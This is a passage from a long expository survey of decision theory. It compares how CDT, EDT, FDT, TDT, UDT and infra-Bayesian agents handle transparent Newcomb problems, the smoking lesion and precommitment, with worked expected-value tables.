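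Leong's follow-up, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, looks at how the wording of a problem guides readers. "The predictor is perfect" sounds true whatever you choose, but "You learn from an infallible source that the predictor will get your choice right" might be true only of the choice you actually make. Similarly, "Box B contains $1 million" is ambiguous, while "Box B contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" gives a rule for every case and then a fact about this one. Leong saw that this counts against erasure. If the wording already shows which statements hold in every case, there may be nothing to erase, and if it doesn't, the real fault is the problem's ambiguity.

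### Decision problems as functions

Abram Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, removes the ambiguity by defining what a decision problem is. The definition has three parts:

- A **decision-point** is a state of belief and preference together with a set of available acts.
- A **decision procedure** is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act.
- A **decision problem** is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a world, where the world is a record of what happened.

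The problem can run the procedure on as many decision-points as it needs, but it cannot access the procedure's source code. Some of these decision-points may turn out to be false in the world the problem returns.

The transparent problem with the full-box rule fits this definition. The function runs the procedure on the decision-point "Box B is full", fills Box B if the procedure one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. It then runs the procedure on a decision-point with the real contents and returns the winnings and the record. This works for every procedure, including the rebel's. The empty-box rule works in the same way. The actual-choice rule doesn't give a function, because it gives no world for the rebel and two for the conformist.

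Demski contrasts two views of what decision theory is for. In the **advice stance**, you imagine someone at a decision-point and tell them what to do, regardless of how they got there. In the **design stance**, you choose a decision procedure and see how well it does in various problems. A person facing a visible million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so an adviser who accepts the situation as given will recommend that. A designer notices that a procedure that two-boxes here will end up with $1,000.

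Demski rejects the view that both sides are right because one is judging acts and the other policies. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, so good advice for one decision shouldn't make it work against the others. An adviser can reply that the person in front of the million no longer benefits from the other decisions, since the predictor has already acted.

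### The smoking lesion

Demski uses the smoking lesion, another standard case in the dispute between CDT and EDT, to show that some problems are defective in a way the advice stance can't detect. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. You would enjoy smoking, and you have to decide whether to smoke.

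CDT recommends smoking, because smoking does you no harm. On the usual view, EDT recommends against it, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion.

Suppose a CDT agent faces this problem. Half the population has the lesion, and 90 percent of people with it smoke, compared with 10 percent of people without it. The agent is told that 90 percent of smokers therefore have the lesion. But a CDT agent smokes whether it has the lesion or not, so over many runs it smokes every time and has the lesion half the time. The 90 percent figure is false for agents like this one. As Demski puts it, a CDT agent that knows it follows CDT can't believe the statistics, or can't believe that they apply to it.

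Any procedure, not just CDT, that receives the same decision-point with and without the lesion will choose the same way in both cases, so its choice can't be correlated with the lesion. To restore the correlation, the lesion would have to change something the agent can observe, for example by giving it an urge to smoke. But an agent that notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives it no further evidence. This is the "tickle defence" of EDT, and if it works, an EDT agent smokes too.

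### Two kinds of calibration

The transparent problem has a similar oddity, since you can't put a two-boxer in front of a full box. Yet Demski finds the transparent problem well defined and the smoking lesion defective. To explain the difference, Demski proposes two conditions on the beliefs that a problem supplies to a procedure.

Both conditions assume that the procedure has no memory, so that each answer depends only on what it receives at that moment. Let P be the true distribution over worlds when a given procedure is put into the problem. The problem is **observation-calibrated** for that procedure if, each time the procedure receives an observation o, the beliefs supplied with it match the true probabilities given o:

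belief in X after observing o = P(X | o), whenever P(o) > 0.

The supplied estimates of utility have to be accurate in the same way. If o has probability zero, the condition doesn't apply.

The smoking lesion fails the condition for a CDT agent because the supplied beliefs include the 90 percent figure when the truth is 50 percent. The transparent problem passes under the full-box rule because a one-boxer who sees a full box is right that it is full. A two-boxer has zero probability of seeing a full box, so the predictor can consider what it would do on seeing one without breaking the condition. The empty-box rule passes for the same reason. The noisy version also passes, since a two-boxer who sees a full box there is right that it is full.

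EDT can't evaluate an act that has probability zero, and calibrated beliefs give probability zero to any act the agent never chooses. Demski considers three repairs. An EDT agent could refuse to choose any act with probability zero, but then a problem could force it into any act by giving the others probability zero. It could have a "trembling hand" that sometimes picks each act by accident. Or calibration could apply only to beliefs about things other than the agent's own acts. Demski prefers the trembling hand to the first repair because an agent with a trembling hand resembles one that learns what its options are worth by occasionally trying them.

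The second condition, **subjective-state calibration**, treats the whole state of belief as the observation. Each run of the problem produces a list of the states in which the procedure was asked for an answer. Whenever a state s appears on the list, the beliefs in s have to match the true probabilities given that s appears:

belief in X in state s = P(X | s occurs in the run).

Now the predictor's questions count too. Suppose the predictor asks a two-boxer to respond to "Box B is full". That state occurs in every run, and in every run the real box is empty, so the agent is certain of something that is always false. Applying the condition to all four policies with a perfect predictor gives this:

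| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | Calibrated | Not calibrated |
| Always two-box | Not calibrated | Calibrated |
| Conformist | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Rebel | Not calibrated | Not calibrated |

The condition fails wherever the agent's answer to the predictor's question makes the question's premise false. All eight combinations pass observation calibration.

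Demski suggests a version of the transparent problem that meets the stricter condition. The predictor asks about a state in which the agent sees what appears to be a full box and has accurate beliefs about whether it really is full. The predictor may then imagine only agents who know they might be imaginary. This changes the problem a good deal, even for CDT. Suppose a CDT agent gives probability m to being the predictor's model, and cares about what the real chooser gets. If it is the model, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth at least $999,000 to a chooser who would otherwise have taken the $1,000. If it is the real chooser, one-boxing costs $1,000. So it one-boxes whenever m is above one in a thousand.

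Demski therefore says that subjective-state calibration suits theories like CDT and EDT, in which agents act on their current beliefs, and that observation calibration suits UDT. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that meets subjective-state calibration, the stricter condition, can be reinterpreted as one that meets observation calibration. The reverse doesn't seem to hold, though Demski could imagine being persuaded that it does. Subjective-state calibration also requires a position on how an agent should reason about which of several copies it might be. If you accept observation calibration and score procedures by their average winnings, one-boxing is better in the transparent problem and UDT is optimal.

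That conclusion depends heavily on the exemption for observations with probability zero. Demski says it seems deeply unfair to describe a problem to an agent incorrectly and still expect the right answer. But this happens to a two-boxer when the predictor asks about a full box, since the real box is empty. A defender of CDT can say that the agent correctly answered a misleading question. The exemption rules this complaint out by definition, and although the definition may be right, a two-boxer has no obvious reason to accept it.

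Under Demski's definition, a decision problem gives the procedure its current beliefs but not the probabilities it held before observing anything. UDT needs those earlier probabilities, so a UDT procedure has to supply its own prior. CDT and EDT can work from the decision-point alone, although CDT also needs causal information.

Demski's essay also mixes up two of the rules. It states the full-box rule but has UDT respond to an empty box as it would under the empty-box rule. A footnote says that the differences between versions of the problem don't matter much on most theories, but they do change what UDT recommends when the box is empty.

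### Agents who don't know themselves

Demski thinks a problem that isn't calibrated for one procedure can still be used to criticise another for which it is calibrated, and that a comparison between two procedures is meaningful if the problem is calibrated for both. A failure of calibration is often a point in a procedure's favour, since it means the procedure can never get into that difficulty, but Demski allows for exceptions where it reflects badly on the procedure.

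David Lewis took the opposite view in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He granted that the tickle defence shows that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he saw no reason to limit decision theory to such agents. We can still ask "what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent", and whether its methods will lead it to the right choice. People often don't know why they want what they want, and someone unsure whether an urge to smoke comes from a lesion could still benefit from advice.

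Demski reads this as an instance of the advice stance, since nobody designing an agent adds flaws on purpose. Demski also notes that Lewis defends only one kind of irrationality, poor self-knowledge, and still requires the agent's probabilities to be coherent. Demski admits that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and would give up calibration for something more realistic, such as a guarantee about what an agent will learn. An agent that can't introspect can still observe its own actions, and over time this should be enough for the tickle defence.

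Self-knowledge doesn't always remove the correlation, though. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner might choose to rat on the other and then fail to do it, or choose not to and then do it anyway. The prisoners' tendencies to slip are highly correlated, but neither influences the other. However well a prisoner knows his own beliefs and desires, he can't tell from them whether he will slip, so what he ends up doing is still evidence about the other prisoner. Observation calibration doesn't exclude this case either, because the slips happen after the procedure has given its answer, and the prisoner's beliefs about them can be perfectly accurate. So CDT and EDT can disagree even about agents who meet Demski's condition.

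You could also reverse Demski's verdict and say that the smoking lesion is well formed and the transparent problem isn't. A CDT agent can live among people whose smoking is correlated with a lesion, although it would be unusual and the statistics would be a poor guide to its own case. But a two-boxer can never face a full box that a perfect predictor filled under the full-box rule, so on this view the transparent problem is the one that involves an impossible situation.

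Each problem contains one statement that some agents make false: "smokers like you usually have the lesion" in the smoking lesion, and "you see that Box B is full" in the transparent problem. Deleting the statement about the lesion removes EDT's reason not to smoke, and with it the disagreement that made the problem interesting. But if you delete the statement about the full box, any agent can still play the game, and different policies still win different amounts.

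## How each decision theory works out its answer

Under the full-box rule, a predictor that is wrong 1 percent of the time fills Box B with probability 0.99 if you would one-box on seeing it full, and with probability 0.01 if you would two-box. In this example, you walk in and see the million.

All the theories tell you to maximise expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares write in a form general enough to cover each of them:

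EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ).

Here x is everything you have observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, and a ↪ oⱼ means that outcome oⱼ would occur if you did a. The theories use the same utilities but interpret the arrow differently, because they differ on what else you should imagine changing when you imagine acting differently.

### CDT and EDT

An EDT agent reads the arrow as ordinary conditioning, and a CDT agent reads it as an intervention on the act. Both also condition on seeing that Box B is full, so they compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. They would also take both if Box B were empty. Neither calculation uses the predictor's accuracy, but the agents' winnings depend on it. The predictor fills Box B for only 1 percent of such agents, so they average $11,000, like any agent committed to taking both boxes.

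EDT can't evaluate an act with probability zero, so an EDT agent that is certain it will one-box does so, and it usually finds the million. If the agent assigns any positive probability to two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing, as it usually does in this problem.

In other problems, a small probability doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If an EDT agent believes it nearly always takes the $1, it treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck, and values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It therefore takes the $1, which keeps its belief true.

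### FDT and timeless decision theory

An FDT agent uses what it sees to decide which variable to set, rather than conditioning on the box being full. Its model has one variable for the output of its decision function on the input "full" and another for the output on "empty". When it sees the million, it imagines different values for the first variable and lets everything that depends on that output change too, including the prediction and therefore the contents of the box.

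Let q be the probability it gives to two-boxing on an empty box. The sums are:

- output "one-box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
- output "two-box": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

The second total has a misprint in the published paper. The right value of q is 1, because under the full-box rule the response to an empty box doesn't affect the prediction. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, and one-boxing's remains much higher for any other q.

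Oddly, in the second sum an agent looking at a million dollars gives 99 percent weight to a case where the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by analogy with a calculator that works out 6288 + 1048. They argue that imagining your act changing while a good prediction of it stays the same is like imagining the calculator showing 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336.

A two-boxer will reply that two-boxing dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and that on FDT's version, switching to two boxes makes you worse off. With a fallible predictor this isn't quite dominance, because neither output does better both when the predictor is right and when it is wrong. If the predictor is right, "one-box" gets $1,000,000 and "two-box" gets $1,000. If it is wrong, "one-box" leads to an empty box and $1,000, while "two-box"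 gets $1,001,000. FDT therefore needs the 99 percent figure to reach its verdict.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, also treats the choice as the output of a computation that the predictor has modelled. In TDT's original form, though, the agent first updates on what it sees. The agent still one-boxes because it reasons that the box would have been empty if its algorithm had output "two-box".

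One way to make this exact is to let the agent use the full box as evidence about whether the predictor got it right, and then change the output and recompute the contents. Let s be the probability it gave, before looking, to one-boxing on a full box. Then

P(predictor right | full) = 0.99s / (0.99s + 0.01(1 − s)).

If s is one half, this is 0.99, and the two outputs are worth $990,010 and $11,000, just as for FDT. But if s is below about 1 percent, the full box is mainly evidence that the predictor made a mistake, and the agent two-boxes. On this reading, whether a TDT agent one-boxes depends on how likely it already thought it was to do so.

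### UDT and the two rules

Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* frames the problem from the position of a decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives a string of memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Before using any input, the algorithm scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

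EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to the course of events E if it implements f. It finds the best mapping, f\*, and then on receiving input X it returns f\*(X).

In the transparent problem there are four mappings to score, the four policies. With a 1 percent error rate in each direction, they earn:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
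| Always one-box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Conformist | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 |
| Rebel | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010 | 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,990 |

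Under the full-box rule, a UDT agent follows the conformist's policy and takes only Box B when it sees the million. Under the empty-box rule, it follows the rebel's policy, taking both boxes when Box B is full and leaving the $1,000 when Box B is empty. It therefore gets nothing one time in a hundred. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see under either rule, and average $11,000.

FDT agrees with UDT under the empty-box rule. On seeing an empty box, the agent sets its output for "empty", which the predictor has modelled. If the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, outputting "one-box" here has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, and outputting "two-box" has one of $11,000. On seeing a full box, the agent sets its output for "full", which doesn't affect the prediction, so it takes the extra $1,000. The two theories can give different answers in other problems,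 because FDT as written chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which matters in some problems with several agents but in none of theirs.

The version of TDT sketched above does badly here because, when it sees an empty box, it does the opposite of what it expected to do. If the agent is confident that it one-boxes on an empty box, it infers from seeing one that the predictor was wrong. A wrong predictor would have filled the box for a two-boxer, so the agent two-boxes. If it is confident that it two-boxes, it infers that the predictor was right, and so prefers to one-box. A UDT agent avoids this by never updating on the box's contents.

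### Committing before the boxes are visible

CDT and EDT agents can get the million if they can bind themselves early enough. If a CDT agent hears about the transparent problem before the predictor has acted, a binding promise to one-box on a full box would help cause the prediction. The agent expects $990,010 with the promise and $11,000 without it, so it would pay up to $979,010 to make it. Once the predictor has acted, the promise can no longer affect the prediction, so it loses the agent $1,000 if the box is full and changes nothing if the box is empty.

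An EDT agent will still bind itself after the prediction, until it sees the box. Making the promise is evidence that the box is full, provided the predictor could foresee the promise. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the general point that the policy CDT favours in advance depends on which earlier standpoint you take and on how the predictor makes its prediction.

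The forum post *Pre-commitment* discusses whether making up your mind is enough, or whether you need a penalty that would stop you from changing it. It answers with two separate conditions. The predictor has to be able to read your commitment, or it won't get you the million, and you have to follow through, or the commitment wasn't binding.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a contract to the opaque problem. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that costs it a further $2,000 if it two-boxes. Signing guarantees a prediction of one-boxing. After signing, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $999,000, so even a CDT agent one-boxes, for a net $700,000. Without the contract it would two-box, which it values at $501,000 if it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so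 it signs. An EDT agent refuses because it would one-box anyway and expects $990,000 without the contract.

The CDT agent's choice depends on the probability p it gives to Box B being full if it doesn't sign. Not signing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it signs only if p is below 0.699. An agent that knows it two-boxes should put p near 0.01. If Box B is transparent, the EDT agent wants the contract too. Without the contract, it will two-box whatever it sees. If the predictor still errs 1 percent of the time, the agent then averages $11,000, while signing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $690,000.

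Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before the prediction, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because that would not change its chance of having the lesion. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for the decision. They also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had.

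Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the first step but rejects the second. He argues that binding turns your future self into something like an automaton, which will take one box but no longer decides anything. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing even though one-boxing is never a rational decision.

Schwarz also doubts that you should bind yourself in advance if you don't know which problem you will face. In his post "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts the million in the opaque box only if you would *two-box* there. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge problem, but those committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. If the predictions in both problems are wrong 1 percent of the time, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers in the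 original ($990,000 against $11,000) and $980,000 less in the Revenge ($11,000 against $991,000). So binding yourself to one-box leaves you better off only if you are more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon. A commenter on the post thinks this condition is easily met, since people often reward those they judge trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. A UDT agent would also have to estimate which of the two it is more likely to meet, because its policy covers both problems.

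### Mechanised causal graphs

So far each theory has come with its own model. MacDermott and colleagues fit the theories into one graph, which makes it easier to see where they differ. The graph has the usual variables for the prediction P, the decision D and the utility U. Each of these has a "mechanism" variable that determines how it responds to its inputs. The mechanism of D, written D̃, is the agent's decision rule, which in the transparent problem is one of the four policies.

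Arrows run from D̃ to D, because the rule determines the act, and from D̃ through the prediction's own mechanism to P, because the predictor responds to the rule. Another arrow runs from P to D, since the agent sees the box. P and D both have arrows into U. The theories then maximise different quantities:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Obs stands for what the agent has observed. In the opaque problem, an EDT agent conditions on its act D, which gives it evidence about D̃ and therefore about the prediction P. CDT intervenes on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the act no longer provides this evidence. In the transparent problem, the agent already knows P, so the act provides no further evidence about it and EDT gives the same answer as CDT. FDT intervenes on D̃, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

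MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories along two axes. The first is whether a theory conditions, intervenes in a physical causal model, or intervenes in a "logical" one, where changing a program's output changes it everywhere the program runs. The second is whether the theory is *updateful*, choosing D given the observation, or *updateless*, choosing D̃ without it. Combining the two axes gives six theories. The last column is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself.

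| Theory | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent problem, only the updateless theories one-box. FDT therefore gets the million because it is updateless, not because of its unusual view of causation. That view does matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In a physical model, the agent's rule and its twin's come from the same source code but neither causes the other, so an updateless CDT agent defects.

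An agent following updateful FDT two-boxes when it sees the million, while one following TDT one-boxes, although both update on what they see. They choose differently because the updateful FDT agent holds the observed contents fixed when it considers a different act, whereas the TDT agent first updates on the contents and then lets them change.

Choosing a rule isn't enough if the agent goes on conditioning on what it sees. Given a full box, the values of two of the rules are

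- always two-box: (0.01 × 1,001,000) / 0.01 = $1,001,000
- conformist: (0.99 × 1,000,000) / 0.99 = $1,000,000

The predictor's accuracy cancels, and two-boxing wins again. An agent has to choose D̃ and also stop conditioning on the box.

Each theory's model requires different evidence. EDT's requires only observations of what similar agents see, do and receive. CDT's requires an experiment that assigns acts at random, run by someone whose interference the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Updateless CDT's requires the same experiment, but with rules assigned at random instead of acts. Nobody knows what experiment FDT's would require, because there is no accepted way to find out what depends on a logical fact. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems of doubtful coherence, such as the smoking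 lesion.

Their condition for a well-defined problem is that an accurate prediction should depend on the decision rule and not on the decision. In this graph, that means P(prediction | D̃) can be written without mentioning D. For the full-box rule with 1 percent error, the probability of a full box is 0.99 if D̃ one-boxes on "full" and 0.01 otherwise. For the empty-box rule, it is 0.99 if D̃ one-boxes on "empty" and 0.01 otherwise. Only these probabilities differ between the two problems, and the arrows are the same, so you can't tell from the graph alone which transparent problem it represents.

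In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines CDT and EDT with structural equations, which specify each variable as a function of its causes and a random term. He or she adds a variable for the agent's own model of the world, so the agent's expected utilities can differ from the true ones. In the opaque problem, for example, a CDT agent who gives even odds that the opaque box contains the million expects $501,000 from two-boxing, while two-boxers average $11,000.

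### Policy-based causal decision theory

Updateless CDT is also called policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett defends it as a replacement for FDT in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Updateless CDT treats the agent's policy as a node in an ordinary causal graph, and the agent intervenes on that node instead of on its act. In the transparent problem, the sums match those in UDT's table, and the agent one-boxes on seeing the million.

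Barnett objects that FDT requires agents to reason from contradictions. A decision function has only one output for a given input. Suppose FDT recommends act a over act b. To evaluate b, the agent must suppose that its function outputs b, which is logically false. Anything follows from a logical falsehood, including that b has a better outcome than a, so FDT should also recommend b.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, since people can reason about unproved mathematical claims without disaster. Their own calculations also give the agent a graph of what depends on its output, so it never has to derive anything from the false supposition. But they admit that nobody knows how to discover such a graph, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

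Barnett proposes that the agent ask what would happen if it used a *different* function, a supposition that is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered this and thought it gained nothing, because the predictor studied the function the agent actually uses, and the agent would still need a reason to imagine the prediction changing along with the function. Barnett's reason is that the predictor physically learned about the agent's policy somehow, so the policy is among the causes of the prediction.

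A CDT defender can object that you don't get to choose your policy. Barnett replies that a policy just pairs each problem with an act, so anyone free to choose the acts is free to choose the policy. This works for acts you have yet to perform, but it is less convincing for the policy you had when the predictor examined you, which determined what the predictor put in the box. Barnett accepts the consequence that choosing to one-box means choosing to have been a one-boxer. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a CDT agent can only wish it had been one.

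In the twin case, the answer depends on what the policy node stands for. Barnett thinks the agent should cooperate because its twin uses the same function, whatever that function is. In the table above, updateless CDT defects. If the node is the compiled program in the agent's own head, changing it doesn't affect the twin. But a purely causal agent can cooperate if the node is the source code that both were compiled from, because changing that code changes them both.

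### Choosing whether to look

Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act more than once, with learning agents in mind. The contents of Box B are part of a hidden state that the agent can't observe directly. Three theories result, which differ in what the agent uses as evidence about this state:

- **action-evidential:** the history so far and the next act;
- **policy-evidential:** the history so far and every act the agent plans to take;
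- **causal:** the history so far.

In "Newcomb with Looking", the agent first decides whether to look into Box B and then takes one box or both. It starts with even odds on a full box and a predictor that errs 1 percent of the time. The six policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look, always one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
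| Look, always two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, conformist | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, rebel | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The causal agent two-boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. Both evidential agents refuse to look and then one-box. For the policy-evidential agent, looking and one-boxing would have the same expected value as one-boxing without looking, but the agent knows that it would take both boxes once it saw what was in Box B.

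An evidential agent would pay to avoid looking into the boxes, because it will two-box if it looks. In the table, the policy-evidential agent expects $11,000 if it looks, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. The action-evidential agent would pay only $489,000, because it doesn't treat its own later two-boxing as a sign that the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares count this aversion to free information against EDT. An FDT agent would pay nothing for a blindfold, since it acts on the same plan whether or not it has looked.

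Everitt and colleagues tie the contents of the box to the act the agent actually performs, as in the actual-choice rule, so an agent that looks in their model faces a different problem from Drescher's transparent one. This is why the conformist and the rebel both get $500,500, the same as when a predictor following that rule tosses a coin for them. Under the full-box rule, the conformist would average $990,010, the best of any policy, and an agent that could stick to that policy would average $10 more by looking than by not looking.

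Everitt and colleagues also prove that for a causal agent, intervening on a whole policy gives the same predictions as intervening on the next act. This doesn't contradict the claim that policy-based CDT one-boxes where CDT doesn't, because in their model a policy is a series of future acts, each set from outside when it occurs, and none of them can affect a box that is already full or empty. In the mechanised graph, the decision rule is in place before the prediction and has an arrow into it. A causal agent that chooses a policy gets the million only if the model includes that arrow.

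## Newcomb problems as functions from policies to outcomes

A Newcomb problem can be stated without causal arrows. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of forum posts about learning agents, treats each problem as a function from policies to outcomes and works out what an agent could learn by playing the problem repeatedly. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her co-author Alex Appel developed the underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism.

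### The outcome map

The agent acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of steps, H. Its policy π gives an act for every string of fewer than H observations. A problem then consists of two functions:

ν : Π × O^(<H) → ΔO and L : (A × O)^H → [0, 1].

Π is the set of policies, A the set of acts, O the set of observations, and ΔO the set of probability distributions over O. The outcome map ν takes a policy and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The loss function L takes the complete record of a round and returns a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). The money you receive counts as the last observation.

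To find a policy's expected loss, you draw the first observation from ν, let the policy respond, draw the next observation from ν, and so on until the round ends. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower expected loss.

In the opaque version you see nothing before you choose, so there are only two policies. With a perfect predictor the map is

- ν(one-box, nothing seen) = $1,000,000 for certain;
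- ν(two-box, nothing seen) = $1,000 for certain.

The map ν represents the predictor's whole effect by taking the policy as an input, so the predictor doesn't appear as a separate variable. The outcome $1,001,000 never occurs because ν maps neither policy to it.

Under the full-box rule, the first observation is the contents of Box B and the second is the money:

- ν(π, nothing seen) = "full" if π one-boxes on a full box, and "empty" if it two-boxes on one;
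- ν(π, full) = $1,000,000 if π one-boxes on a full box, and $1,001,000 if it two-boxes on one;
- ν(π, empty) = $0 if π one-boxes on an empty box, and $1,000 if it two-boxes on one.

The $1,001,000 in the second line only completes the definition and has no effect, since an agent whose policy would earn it never sees a full box. The empty-box rule changes only the first line, so that the contents depend on the action π specifies for an empty box. The actual-choice rule has no outcome map because there is no value to assign to the rebel, which is also why the rule fails Demski's definition of a decision problem.

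Demski's functions can evaluate a decision procedure at any state of belief, true or false. An outcome map depends only on the policy, so two agents with the same policy face the same probabilities however differently they reason.

### From dollars to losses

The loss function has to lie between 0 and 1, so the dollar amounts need rescaling. If w is the amount won, the natural formula is

L = (best − w) / (best − worst),

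where "best" and "worst" are the largest and smallest amounts that can occur. In the opaque version, $1,000,000 becomes 0 and $1,000 becomes 1. Under the full-box rule the worst amount is $0, so $1,000,000 becomes 0, $1,000 becomes 0.999 and $0 becomes 1. Under the empty-box rule the amounts run from $1,000 to $1,001,000, and $1,000,000 becomes 0.001. (The series has 0.000999 there, because it divides by $1,001,000 while still giving $1,000 a loss of 1. The slip is too small to change any ranking.)

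The formula's graph is a straight line, so the policy with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected winnings, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities in the learning agent's model sometimes don't add up to 1.

### Planning for the worst guess

Theories of learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explained why this assumption fails when the world contains a predictor. An agent and its predictor can't have perfect models of each other, since either could then defy the other's prediction, as the rebel does. If the predictor can simulate the agent, the agent can have only a partial description of the predictor.

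An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In Kosoy's example, you believe only that every second bit in an infinite string is 0. A Bayesian would also have to assign probabilities to the other bits, but an infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions that agree with this belief, which leaves the other bits unconstrained. Economists call uncertainty without assigned probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

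The agent rates each policy by its worst expected result over the set and picks the policy whose worst result is best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has paid better for a long time, because whatever sets the probabilities could lower the first machine's once the agent switches.

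In a Newcomb problem, the part that the agent leaves open is the prediction. Its model of a round works like this:

1. The predictor guesses a policy. Every guess is possible, and the model gives them no probabilities.
2. The outcome map, applied to the *guessed* policy, supplies the next observation.
3. The agent acts. If the guessed policy would have done the same thing, the round continues.
4. If the guessed policy would have done something else, the agent has contradicted a perfect predictor. Nothing can follow, and the probability of that branch disappears.
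5. At the end of the round, the predictor makes a fresh guess.

Because probability can disappear, the model uses what the series calls contributions. A contribution θ on a set X gives each x a number between 0 and 1, with

Σₓ θ(x) ≤ 1.

Whatever is missing from 1 is the probability of a contradiction. A state of uncertainty is then a set Θ of contributions, and its expected loss is the largest that any member gives:

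E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) · L(x).

The series requires Θ to be closed and convex, and to contain the contribution that is zero everywhere and every contribution smaller than one already in the set. It calls such a set a supracontribution. These additions cannot raise the maximum, because losses are never negative. The complete model is called a "supra-POMDP", after the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that sees only part of the world's state.

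In the opaque version, suppose first that the agent one-boxes. If the predictor guessed one-boxing, the agent gets the million and the loss is 0. A guess of two-boxing leads to a contradiction, so that branch has no probability and adds no loss. The worst case is therefore 0. Now suppose the agent two-boxes. A guess of one-boxing leads to a contradiction, and a guess of two-boxing leads to $1,000 and a loss of 1, so the worst case is 1. The agent therefore one-boxes, however many rounds it plays.

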